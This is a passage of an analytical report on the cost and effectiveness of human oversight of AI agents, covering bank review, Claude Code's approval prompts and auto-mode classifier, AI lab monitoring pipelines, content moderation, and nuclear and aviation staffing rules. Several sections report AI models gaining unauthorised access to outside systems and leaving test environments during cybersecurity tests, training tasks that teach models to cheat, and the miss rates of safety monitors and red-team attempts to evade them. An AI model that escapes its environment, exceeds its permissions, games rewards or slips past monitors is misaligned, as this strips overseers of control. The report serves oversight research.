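| Halve the token price | 10 to 12.5% lower |
| Switch to a model that costs 96% less | 19 to 24% lower |
| The same switch, if the share of cases reviewed rises from 15% to 20% | Between 1% lower and 6% higher |

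According to McKinsey, an older lightweight model cost about 96 per cent less per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in July 2026. The saving disappears if the cheaper model makes enough extra mistakes that five more cases in every hundred go to a person.

Falling token prices also reduce the bank's costs without any action on its part. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* cites an estimate that the price of AI as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens to $0.07 by the end of 2024. As token prices fall, review makes up a larger share of the bank's variable costs. If the price halved and nothing else changed, that share would be 80 to 83 per cent.

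Fixed costs reduce both savings. In one of McKinsey's examples, an agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000. Each extra customer costs about $2, and $5,000 to $10,000 of the original bill is fixed. If the same share of oversight costs is variable here, halving review time would cut the total bill by 12 to 19 per cent, and halving the token price would cut it by 3 to 6 per cent.

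We can use the same example to roughly check the estimate. Oversight would cost about $1.45 per customer. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of sign-ups, so each review would cost $7 to $15, enough to pay for 10 to 20 minutes of work at the salaries assumed for the bank. That is a plausible amount of time to check a new customer's documents. But McKinsey doesn't describe a sample or method for its estimate of 70 to 75 per cent, so the bank should measure its own costs before relying on that figure.

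The bank could also review fewer cases. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that review should depend on risk. A large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgement, while an agent that only assembles documents may not. CIO Dive reports that McKinsey expects one bank employee to supervise 20 to 30 agents. That employee would have only two or three minutes per hour for each agent, so most of the agents' work would have to go ahead without anyone checking it.

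### Why developers stopped reading approval prompts

Programming is different, because generating code uses many tokens and developers review the code in the middle of their other work, so the review doesn't appear as a separate cost. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, its default setting was to show the developer what it was about to do and wait for approval before running a command or changing a file.

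Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that developers approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless, so these rates don't prove that developers had stopped reading the prompts. Their settings are stronger evidence. About 62 per cent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the program not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

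Anthropic then ran what amounts to a seeded test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, an automated check that approves or blocks actions in the developer's place. The published totals imply the following:

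| 1,053 dangerous commands | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, so the two were close substitutes. The testers rejected only 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode allowed, where a second opinion would have helped most, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked.

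The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake could not harm their own code, so real developers may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in justifying its product. But the testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits the earlier evidence on rare errors, and developers would probably show some of it over a long working day.

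### What the automated check misses

Auto mode sends only some actions to a model for judgement. It lets the agent read files and edit the project it is working on without review, because a developer can easily undo those edits. In a quick first pass, a model approves or blocks each remaining action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a slower second pass reasons about whether the user had authorised it. Neither pass includes the agent's explanation of its actions, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the decision.

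A blocked agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task. If it is blocked three times in a row or 20 times in a session, a person has to take over.

Anthropic measured both false alarms and misses. On 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the two passes together also missed more than the quick pass alone, letting through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

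Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. People who performed like the paid testers would stop one or two of the dangerous actions. At ten seconds per prompt, they would need about 28 hours to review all 10,000.

False alarms can make such a check look more useful than it is. The payroll company Gusto found that auto mode blocked something in about 10 per cent of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a block. To judge the check's usefulness, Gusto would need to know how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

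Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because developers chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the sessions.

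Outside testing improved the check quickly, whereas training a thousand developers to read prompts more carefully would take much longer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past the check, and Anthropic revised it in response. In a second round, on examples that Anthropic had not seen, the revised check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught.

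In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Asking the user is most useful in these cases, because only the user can say what they meant. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people were reading the plans. The bank could therefore ask reviewers to approve an agent's plan for a batch of refunds and leave the individual refunds to an automated check.

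Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer steps in advance than new users and stepped in more often when they saw something going wrong. The Decoder, reporting on a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026, says new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Notes on the study at jc-aiwiki put the figure above 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Stepping in works only if users are watching and the mistake can still be undone.

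Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that adding reviewing agents doesn't remove the risk of mistakes if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. In one of their examples, a company doesn't realise it wants human approval for large refunds until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. They expect human judgement about what people want to become one of the main bottlenecks as writing code gets cheaper.

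Anthropic calls auto mode's check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and still advises developers to read the agent's actions themselves when those actions change important live systems. Given the experiment with the paid testers, the bank should ask how carefully developers would read them. A developer who sees three such prompts a week is much more likely to read them carefully than one who sees a hundred a day.

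### What the AI laboratories changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies then extended their automated monitoring, though Anthropic had already started moving people to security work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also paused most new product features and moved some researchers to safeguards. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The engineers reduced the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing network traffic by default and installed better monitoring. Anthropic was therefore using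 their time mostly to build tools rather than to watch agents.

If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, 150 of them cost about $165,000 a day. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing past data to find out what its agents had accessed. The two efforts had different purposes, and the $400,000 figure is a guess, but the comparison suggests that checking agents' work afterwards can be expensive.

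Anthropic also ran short of people to deal with its automated alerts. It trains models partly on practice tasks that reward success, and a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, and a person had to judge each flag. By spring 2026, faulty tasks were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use and brought the flagged tasks back only after fixing them.

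In some cases, reviewers dismissed the monitors' correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a flag, which should reduce these mistakes but will also add work.

Before July, Anthropic mostly checked its models' test sessions afterwards, by running automated reviews on a sample of them. It has since added a check that runs during its own cybersecurity tests. If the check detects an attempt to leave the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

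In its August report on the incident, OpenAI said it aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Its monitors examine the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. They should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

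Pausing by default protects against slow or uncertain reviewers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that an advisory review can record a rejection while the action goes ahead. OpenAI's rule pauses work when reviewers are in doubt, though this also stops some harmless work. The rule also requires staff around the clock, which takes five or six employees per seat at the bank's availability factor.

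The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October, OpenAI's monitoring covered every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model. It also covered all internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

OpenAI's system examines suspicious activity more closely than the rest. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that a cheap first screen looks for warning patterns inside the model and accepts many false alarms to miss less. An AI reviewer reads whatever the screen flags, and an investigating agent examines cases that still look worrying. The AI reviewer also receives a random 5 per cent of the activity that passed the first screen.

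Suppose the first screen flags 2,000 of 100,000 sessions. The AI reviewer reads those and a random 5% of the rest, about 6,900 sessions instead of 100,000. If the screen missed 100 worrying sessions, the sample will contain about five of them, from which OpenAI can estimate the total missed. The riskiest training and all internal Codex use skip the first screen and go straight to the AI reviewer, so its workload isn't reduced there.

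OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment and more than 30 hours before the outside systems were breached. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that this was the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent check. A monitor is also easier to build for an incident you have already studied. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when the monitors flagged another unauthorised connection to the internet within 15 minutes and a person began examining it three minutes later.

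### From hiring moderators to replacing them

Social media companies faced this choice earlier than most, and had far more cases to review. In May 2017, after users had broadcast killings and suicides on Facebook, the company said it would add 3,000 people to the 4,500 who reviewed reported posts. By 2019 it had about 15,000 reviewers, most of whom worked for contractors.

In March 2020, YouTube sent human reviewers home because of the pandemic and let its software remove more videos without a person checking. It removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months. The number restored after appeals rose from 41,000 to about 160,000, or from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of removals. YouTube had deliberately accepted more wrongful removals to reduce the amount of harmful material online. It brought more human reviewers back later that year.

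The moderation job cuts of 2025 were meant to be permanent. TikTok planned to replace about 150 moderators in Berlin with AI and contractors, and some of them went on strike in July. In August it told staff in Britain that hundreds of moderation jobs were at risk, and said that its automated systems already made more than 85 per cent of its removals. The Communication Workers Union called the AI replacements "hastily developed" and "immature", and noted that the announcement came just before a vote on union recognition. TikTok replied that it was moving the work to fewer places and using better technology to make moderation faster and more effective.

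The 85 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many moderators TikTok needs. As with the bank's approvals, people are left with the slow cases, which for TikTok are posts that depend on slang, irony or local politics. The figure is also a share of removals, so it leaves out harmful posts that nobody found and the time moderators spend on posts they decide to keep.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back its automated checks in January 2025 because they were removing too much content. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. It limited automatic scanning to illegal content and severe violations, and began waiting for user reports before acting on less severe ones. This reduces wrongful removals without hiring anyone, but it shifts some of the checking to users. In the same year, a Meta contractor in Barcelona laid off about 2,000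 people after losing moderation work.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated systems are. A platform that measures accuracy by successful appeals will count only the wrongful removals that users contest, and will miss harmful posts that its software left up. In October 2025, the European Commission said in a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process didn't let users explain their case or send evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, a low rate of successful appeals could mean that appeals are hard to win.

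To measure how much harm a staff cut does, a platform would need experienced moderators to review random samples of posts before and after the cut, including posts its software had left alone. Each language would need its own sample, because software that works well in English may do badly in Maltese.

### What it is like to be the reviewer

The remaining staff have to deal with whatever the software produces. Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington heard about this work from an industry panel and from organisations they spoke with. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, they report that drafting a document used to take about 80 per cent of the effort and reviewing it about 20 per cent, but that with AI the shares have reversed.

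Review can take up a larger share of the work even if each review takes no longer. If a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour, review becomes 80 per cent of the work. The greater problem is volume, because the writer could now produce 16 reports in the time it used to take to write one. Tate and Yang say that a plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to correct. They also describe people producing documents in fields they don't know, which leaves experts to find the basic mistakes as well as the subtle ones.

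Some reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up. The organisations also reported burnout and high turnover among these experts. When one resigns, the replacement may be a more junior employee who trusts the AI's work and approves it quickly. The queue would then move faster while the checking got worse. Companies are also hiring fewer junior employees, so fewer people will learn enough to become expert reviewers. Tate and Yang give no sample size or interview method, so their account shows that these problems exist but not how common they are.

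*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists give the agents repeatable tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a graph. They don't watch the agents continuously, but afterwards they examine the results and the records of what the agents did.

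Some tasks that looked complete turned out to rely on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. A reviewer who saw only the finished graph could easily have approved it. These scientists' job was to check the work, and they had expert knowledge, full records and the time to study them. A bank reviewer with three minutes per payment has much less of all three.

Passi and Singh argue that people must be able to understand, observe and control an agent before they can intervene effectively. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They recommend making people responsible for oversight only if those people also get the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. By that standard, a bank that can't provide these should limit the agent's permissions before it adds another approval button.

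## When do regulators let equipment replace a required person?

A bank can decide for itself how many people review an agent's work, but in some industries the law sets the number of people on duty. A company in one of those industries that wants to replace one of them with equipment has to convince a regulator first.

### The minimum crew of a nuclear control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift in July 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. US federal regulations list the numbers by reactor and control room. Senior operators hold a higher licence and direct the others.

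| Reactors running | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room. Each fuelled reactor must also have a licensed person at its controls.

The American company NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and one control room. The table doesn't cover such a plant, and the rule, read literally, would require 12 people at the controls. NuScale first proposed a crew of six and later cut it to three, with one person as both shift manager and control room supervisor and two more at the controls. At the bank's availability factor of 5.5 employees per seat, the smaller crew would need 16 or 17 fewer employees.

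The smaller crew also had no *shift technical advisor*, an engineer who advises the operators when something goes wrong. The NRC had required plants to have one on duty since 1980, also because of Three Mile Island.

### How NuScale tested a crew of three

NuScale (2021) published its staffing plan together with the NRC's evaluation of it. NuScale began with a *task analysis*, which lists the crew's tasks and, for each one, how long it takes, how much time is available and how many people it needs. The analysis identified 27 tasks for the technical advisor. The supervisor was already responsible for 17 of them, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were routine notifications that could wait.

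NuScale then wrote three scenarios meant to overload a small crew. They included an accident in which operators had to add water to a reactor, events affecting several reactors at once, and failures of the automation. A computer picked the initial events at random from a list of the most demanding tasks, which made it harder for the designers to choose easy events.

In May 2019, two crews of three ran all three scenarios in a full simulator of the control room. They had received 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours of simulator training for an earlier test, and another 34 hours of preparation for this one. That preparation included only 3 of the 20 events in the scenarios.

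| Measure | Acceptable result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Completed, and within any time limit | All but one administrative task, which had no time limit |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 100 | Not high enough to harm performance | Averages of 13 to 21, depending on position; highest score 80 |
| Awareness of the plant's condition | Consistently high scores on questionnaires | 90 to 100%, average 97% |

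The score of 80 came from a supervisor in a scenario that NuScale had designed so that the crew could not save the reactor core. NRC staff watched recordings of every run and sent NuScale 15 questions. In one, they asked whether it mattered that all three operators had been in the room throughout, when the plan allowed one to be elsewhere on the site. The staff concluded that it didn't, because two people could do all the urgent tasks.

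Six successful runs are weak evidence by themselves, because a crew that failed one run in five would still pass all six about a quarter of the time. The stronger evidence is the design of the reactor, which cools itself without pumps or human help. According to *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, operators don't have to intervene for 72 hours in any accident the plant is designed to withstand. Only two human actions matter in the rarer accidents that exceed the plant's design limits. One person can do either from the control room, and has about 90 minutes to act in the most urgent case.

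Operators now learn much of the engineering knowledge that the technical advisor was meant to supply, but NRC staff concluded that better training alone did not justify removing the position. They accepted its removal because, in addition to the training, the displays had improved and the reactor requires few human actions.

The trials checked whether crews had too much work, but NuScale's crews may have too little. Workload averaged about 20 out of 100 during staged emergencies, which suggests that ordinary shifts will be very quiet. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the crew of three but called the plan "a major departure" that could set a strong precedent. It warned that operators could become over-confident in the computer interface, and asked for drills in which the interface fails partially and confusingly as well as completely. It also recommended adding an independent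 engineer while the first plant started up.

The NRC approved the plan with conditions in May 2021. The plant must keep the displays that NuScale tested and still require no operator action in the accidents it is designed for. Other employees must handle firefighting and calls to outside agencies. NuScale was already planning to raise each reactor's output from 50 to 60 megawatts, and the NRC said more evaluation would be needed if a change like that broke the conditions. A company that builds the plant must also apply for its own exemption from the staffing rule.

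The NRC has since made this approach part of its ordinary rules for new reactors. Under a newer section of the eCFR, a company whose plant depends on operators to control an accident proposes its own crew size and must support it with human factors analysis. NRC guidance describes this as an alternative to having the regulator set the number. The FAA could use a similar test for air traffic control, where it lowered its staffing target before measuring what its new equipment would save.

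### Why Europe kept two pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so airlines could put fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to study whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

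In June 2025, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the conclusion that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety with current cockpits. More research and new technology would have to come first. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which was written for EASA but does not necessarily reflect its views, explains the difficulties.

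A pilot flying alone has nobody to catch a mistake. In one simulator experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the resting pilot came back. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues say current technology can't check every decision.

Grogginess after waking, known as *sleep inertia*, can impair a pilot's performance for up to 35 minutes. A procedure could keep the pilot away from the controls for that long, but most participants in one experiment found such a rule hard to follow, and few captains would wait in a real emergency.

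Meanwhile, the pilot at the controls may fall asleep too. In another experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. In a 1971 study, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. A cabin attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would still go undiscovered for seven and a half minutes on average. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew to do this.

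The most demanding case is a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

Some of the evidence was more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part. Airlines already let one pilot nap in flight for up to 45 minutes, with 20 minutes to recover afterwards, but the solo periods in the proposal would last two hours or more.

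| | NuScale's crew of three | One pilot during the cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent human action | About 90 minutes | 15 to 30 seconds |
| Second opinion | Another senior operator on the shift | A sleeping colleague |
| Tests | Six runs, all successful | Experiments with mixed results |
| Evidence about the equipment | A full simulator, which the NRC examined | Few details from manufacturers |

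Rutten and colleagues repeatedly write that they couldn't estimate how well the manufacturers' proposed systems would support pilots, because the manufacturers hadn't provided the details. Better evidence might change the answer for some risks, but not how long a sleeping pilot has to find a mask. The international pilots' federation IFALPA goes further, arguing that automation can't make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs depend on the rule, but the experiments support much of its case.

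For AI agents, these two cases suggest asking how soon a person must act when the software fails. An agent that can safely wait an hour for an answer is more like NuScale's reactor, while one that sends irreversible payments within seconds is more like the aircraft.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, but unlike the two staffing rules, it sets no minimum number of people for most of them. The high-risk category would include a system that decided who could have a loan, but probably not the bank's refund agent.

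Article 14 divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Built-in measures include a stop button and a display of the system's limitations, while a deployer might adopt a procedure for reviewing doubtful cases. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and interrupt the system. Under the article, they should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the evidence reviewed earlier suggests that awareness alone won't prevent it.

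Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It otherwise leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

A bank could therefore appoint two well-trained reviewers for a system that makes 5,000 credit decisions a day, and no article explicitly requires more. A regulator could still argue that the reviewers lacked support, or that nobody could oversee the system effectively at that speed, but it would have to do so case by case, without a ratio like the one in China's robotaxi guidelines or a required trial like NuScale's. The provider knows how often the system fails and the deployer knows how busy its reviewers are, so neither can calculate how many reviewers the system needs unless they share those figures.

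The Act does set a minimum number of people for remote biometric identification, which includes software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a name. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the places where a false match does the most harm.

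If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches, one reviewer would let through 100 out of 1,000, and two whose mistakes were independent would let through 10. But two reviewers looking at the same blurred photograph would probably make many of the same mistakes, so hiring the second would help much less. A sharper image might then help more than a third reviewer.

Deployers have more time to prepare than under the original Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, including credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

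### Singapore's guidance for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. Under the draft, banks should match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk of each use, and should have adequate capability and capacity for the AI they use.

"Capacity" is closer to a staffing requirement than anything in Article 26, though the draft doesn't give a number either. The bank in the earlier example could offer its queue calculation and seeded test results as evidence of capacity. A regulator could check both and ask for them again whenever the bank gave the agent more work.

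A separate, voluntary framework, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, covers AI agents in any industry. It suggests requiring human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and auditing whether that approval remains effective. Reviewers would then spend their time on actions that can't be usefully corrected later.

### Can an oversight requirement make things worse?

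Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks many such requirements do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The requirement then makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. When the system causes harm, the official who approved the decision gets the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

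Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then reject the plan. The NRC demanded similar evidence from NuScale, so the proposal has some precedent. Complying would be expensive for a small town buying one piece of software, though several towns could share a trial.

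One reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price would say that a benefits claimant may deserve to be heard by a human being, even one who rarely corrects the software. This is a good reason, but it doesn't answer Green's worry about safety, because an agency could still cite that person as proof that it had controlled the errors.

Another reply is to accept Green's diagnosis and try to improve the oversight. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, has argued for supervising the overseers too, through institutions that assume any overseer may fail. Seeded tests are a practical way to do this. The trials described earlier also count against the strongest reading of Green's argument, because people with the right evidence improved on an AI fact-checker's results when they decided only the cases where its confidence was low.

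His point about blame is harder to answer. Article 26 helps by requiring that the overseer have authority, but an overseer with only three minutes per case can still be blamed for a system that someone else chose. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the deployer to record how many cases each overseer handled and how long each case took.

### Who supervises the AI companies?

Governments also have to choose between staff and tools when they supervise AI companies. In 2025 the European Commission said that its AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. That year it also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, including risk assessment and tools for testing models.

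If each employee costs €100,000 a year, the staff cost about €12.5 million a year. The outside work, spread over three years, would cost €3 million a year, about a quarter as much. That figure overstates the spending on tools, because much of the contract pays for outside expertise.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but doesn't enforce a law. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. If each technical employee cost £150,000, they would account for about £15 million, leaving most of the budget for other employees, computing, research grants and contractors. The institute has released its main testing software, Inspect, for free, so other governments and companies can run tests without building their own.

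These comparisons are rough, because the two bodies do different jobs and neither total separates staff from tools. A regulator also needs lawyers to write decisions that will withstand a court challenge, which testing software can't do. The most useful number would be how many models each body can examine properly before release, but headcount and budget don't measure that.

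## How can an organisation find where its next investment does most?

Headcount and budget are poor measures of oversight inside a company too. A bank can learn more by following harmful actions through each stage of checking and counting how many get past each one. It can then improve the stage where spending would stop the most of these actions, and count again, because improving one stage changes how much improving the others would help.

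### Following fifty harmful actions

Suppose the bank's agent now carries out 10,000 actions a day, and 50 of them are harmful. An automated check flags 40 of the harmful actions and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, which makes 1,035 flags in all. Five reviewers each read 100 flagged actions a day, in random order, and recognise 80 per cent of the harmful ones. Flagged actions that nobody has read by the end of the day go ahead.

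Harmful actions stopped = harmful actions × share flagged × share of flags read × catch rate

50 × 0.80 × 0.48 × 0.80 = about 15

The bank can count where the other 35 get through, and then do the same after each improvement:

| Harmful actions per day | At first | False alarms halved | Reviewers also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged but not read | 21 | 3 | 3 |
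| Read but not recognised | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Stopped | 15 | 30 | 33 |

The same formula gives the value of each possible next step:

| Extra harmful actions stopped per day | At first | False alarms halved | Reviewers also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth reviewer | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Training that raises the catch rate to 90% | 1.9 | 3.7 | – |
| Halving false alarms (or halving them again) | 14.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
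| A check that flags 45 of the 50 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

At first the reviewers read fewer than half of the flags, and 25 of every 26 flags are false alarms. Halving the false alarms lets them read 93 per cent of the flags, so they see 37 harmful actions a day instead of 19. Training is then worth almost twice as much, because reviewers have more harmful actions to recognise. A sixth reviewer is worth less, because only about 38 flags a day are left unread.

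Reviewers never see the 10 harmful actions that the check doesn't flag, so even an unlimited number of perfect reviewers would stop only 40 of the 50. Once the bank has halved the false alarms and trained its reviewers, a check that flags more of the harmful actions becomes the best investment in the table.

Halving false alarms may make the check miss more harmful actions, as stricter checks usually do. If it flagged only 36 harmful actions a day, the reviewers would still stop 27. If it flagged only 20, they would stop 15, as they did at the start, but 30 harmful actions a day would now pass without a flag.

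The bank should also try changes that cost almost nothing. If the check can rank its flags, and the 500 most suspicious contain 30 of the 40 harmful actions, reading those 500 first would stop 24 harmful actions. The bank could also hold unread flags overnight instead of letting them go ahead. That would delay 21 harmful actions and 514 harmless ones, which makes sense if a harmful action does the bank more damage than delaying about 25 customers.

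### Adding the cost

Filling one reviewer's seat on weekdays takes about 1.3 employees at the working hours assumed earlier, so it costs $91,000 a year. We assume that the tool that halves false alarms costs as much as the earlier alert system ($250,000 to install and $50,000 a year to maintain), and that seven employees take a $1,500 course each year.

| | Cost per year | Cost per harmful action stopped, at first | After halving false alarms |
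|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth reviewer | $91,000 | $113 | $157 |
| Training | $10,500 | $21 | $11 |
| Halving false alarms, if the tool lasts five years | $100,000 | $27 | – |

Training costs the least per action stopped from the start, but it stops only two more a day, so the bank should buy both the course and the tool. The assumed ten-point rise in the catch rate is the least supported figure, since no trial described earlier showed that a course achieves it. Even if the course raised the rate by only three points, it would cost only about $36 per action stopped once the false alarms had been halved.

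To stop 30 harmful actions a day without the tool, the bank would need reviewers to read about 963 flags, or 4.6 more seats. The tool is cheaper than those seats if it stays useful for longer than its break-even life:

Break-even life in years = price / (seats replaced × yearly cost of a seat − yearly upkeep)

250,000 / (4.6 × 91,000 − 50,000) = 0.68, or about eight months

If the upkeep costs more than the seats, the tool never pays for itself. This can happen when the agent does less work than the bank expected:

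| Actions per day | Extra harmful actions stopped | Seats replaced | Break-even life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Never |
| 7,500 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 15 months |
| 10,000 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 8 months |
| 20,000 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 8 months |

At 5,000 actions, five reviewers can already read nearly every flag. At 20,000, even with the tool, they can't keep up, so its benefit stops growing unless the bank also hires. A fall in volume therefore weakens the case for the tool more than a rise strengthens it. If 5,000 and 10,000 are equally likely, the tool replaces 2.4 seats on average, and its break-even life is about 18 months. Using the average volume of 7,500 would give 15 months.

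The tool's useful life is uncertain too, because a new version of the agent could make it obsolete. If the vendor also rented it out for $15,000 a month, including upkeep, renting would cost less than buying for any period shorter than 23 months.

The bank could also change the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 10,000 actions a day, the extra review would occupy almost ten of the bank's reviewers, so agents with similar accuracy can differ substantially in what they cost to oversee.

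### What to measure

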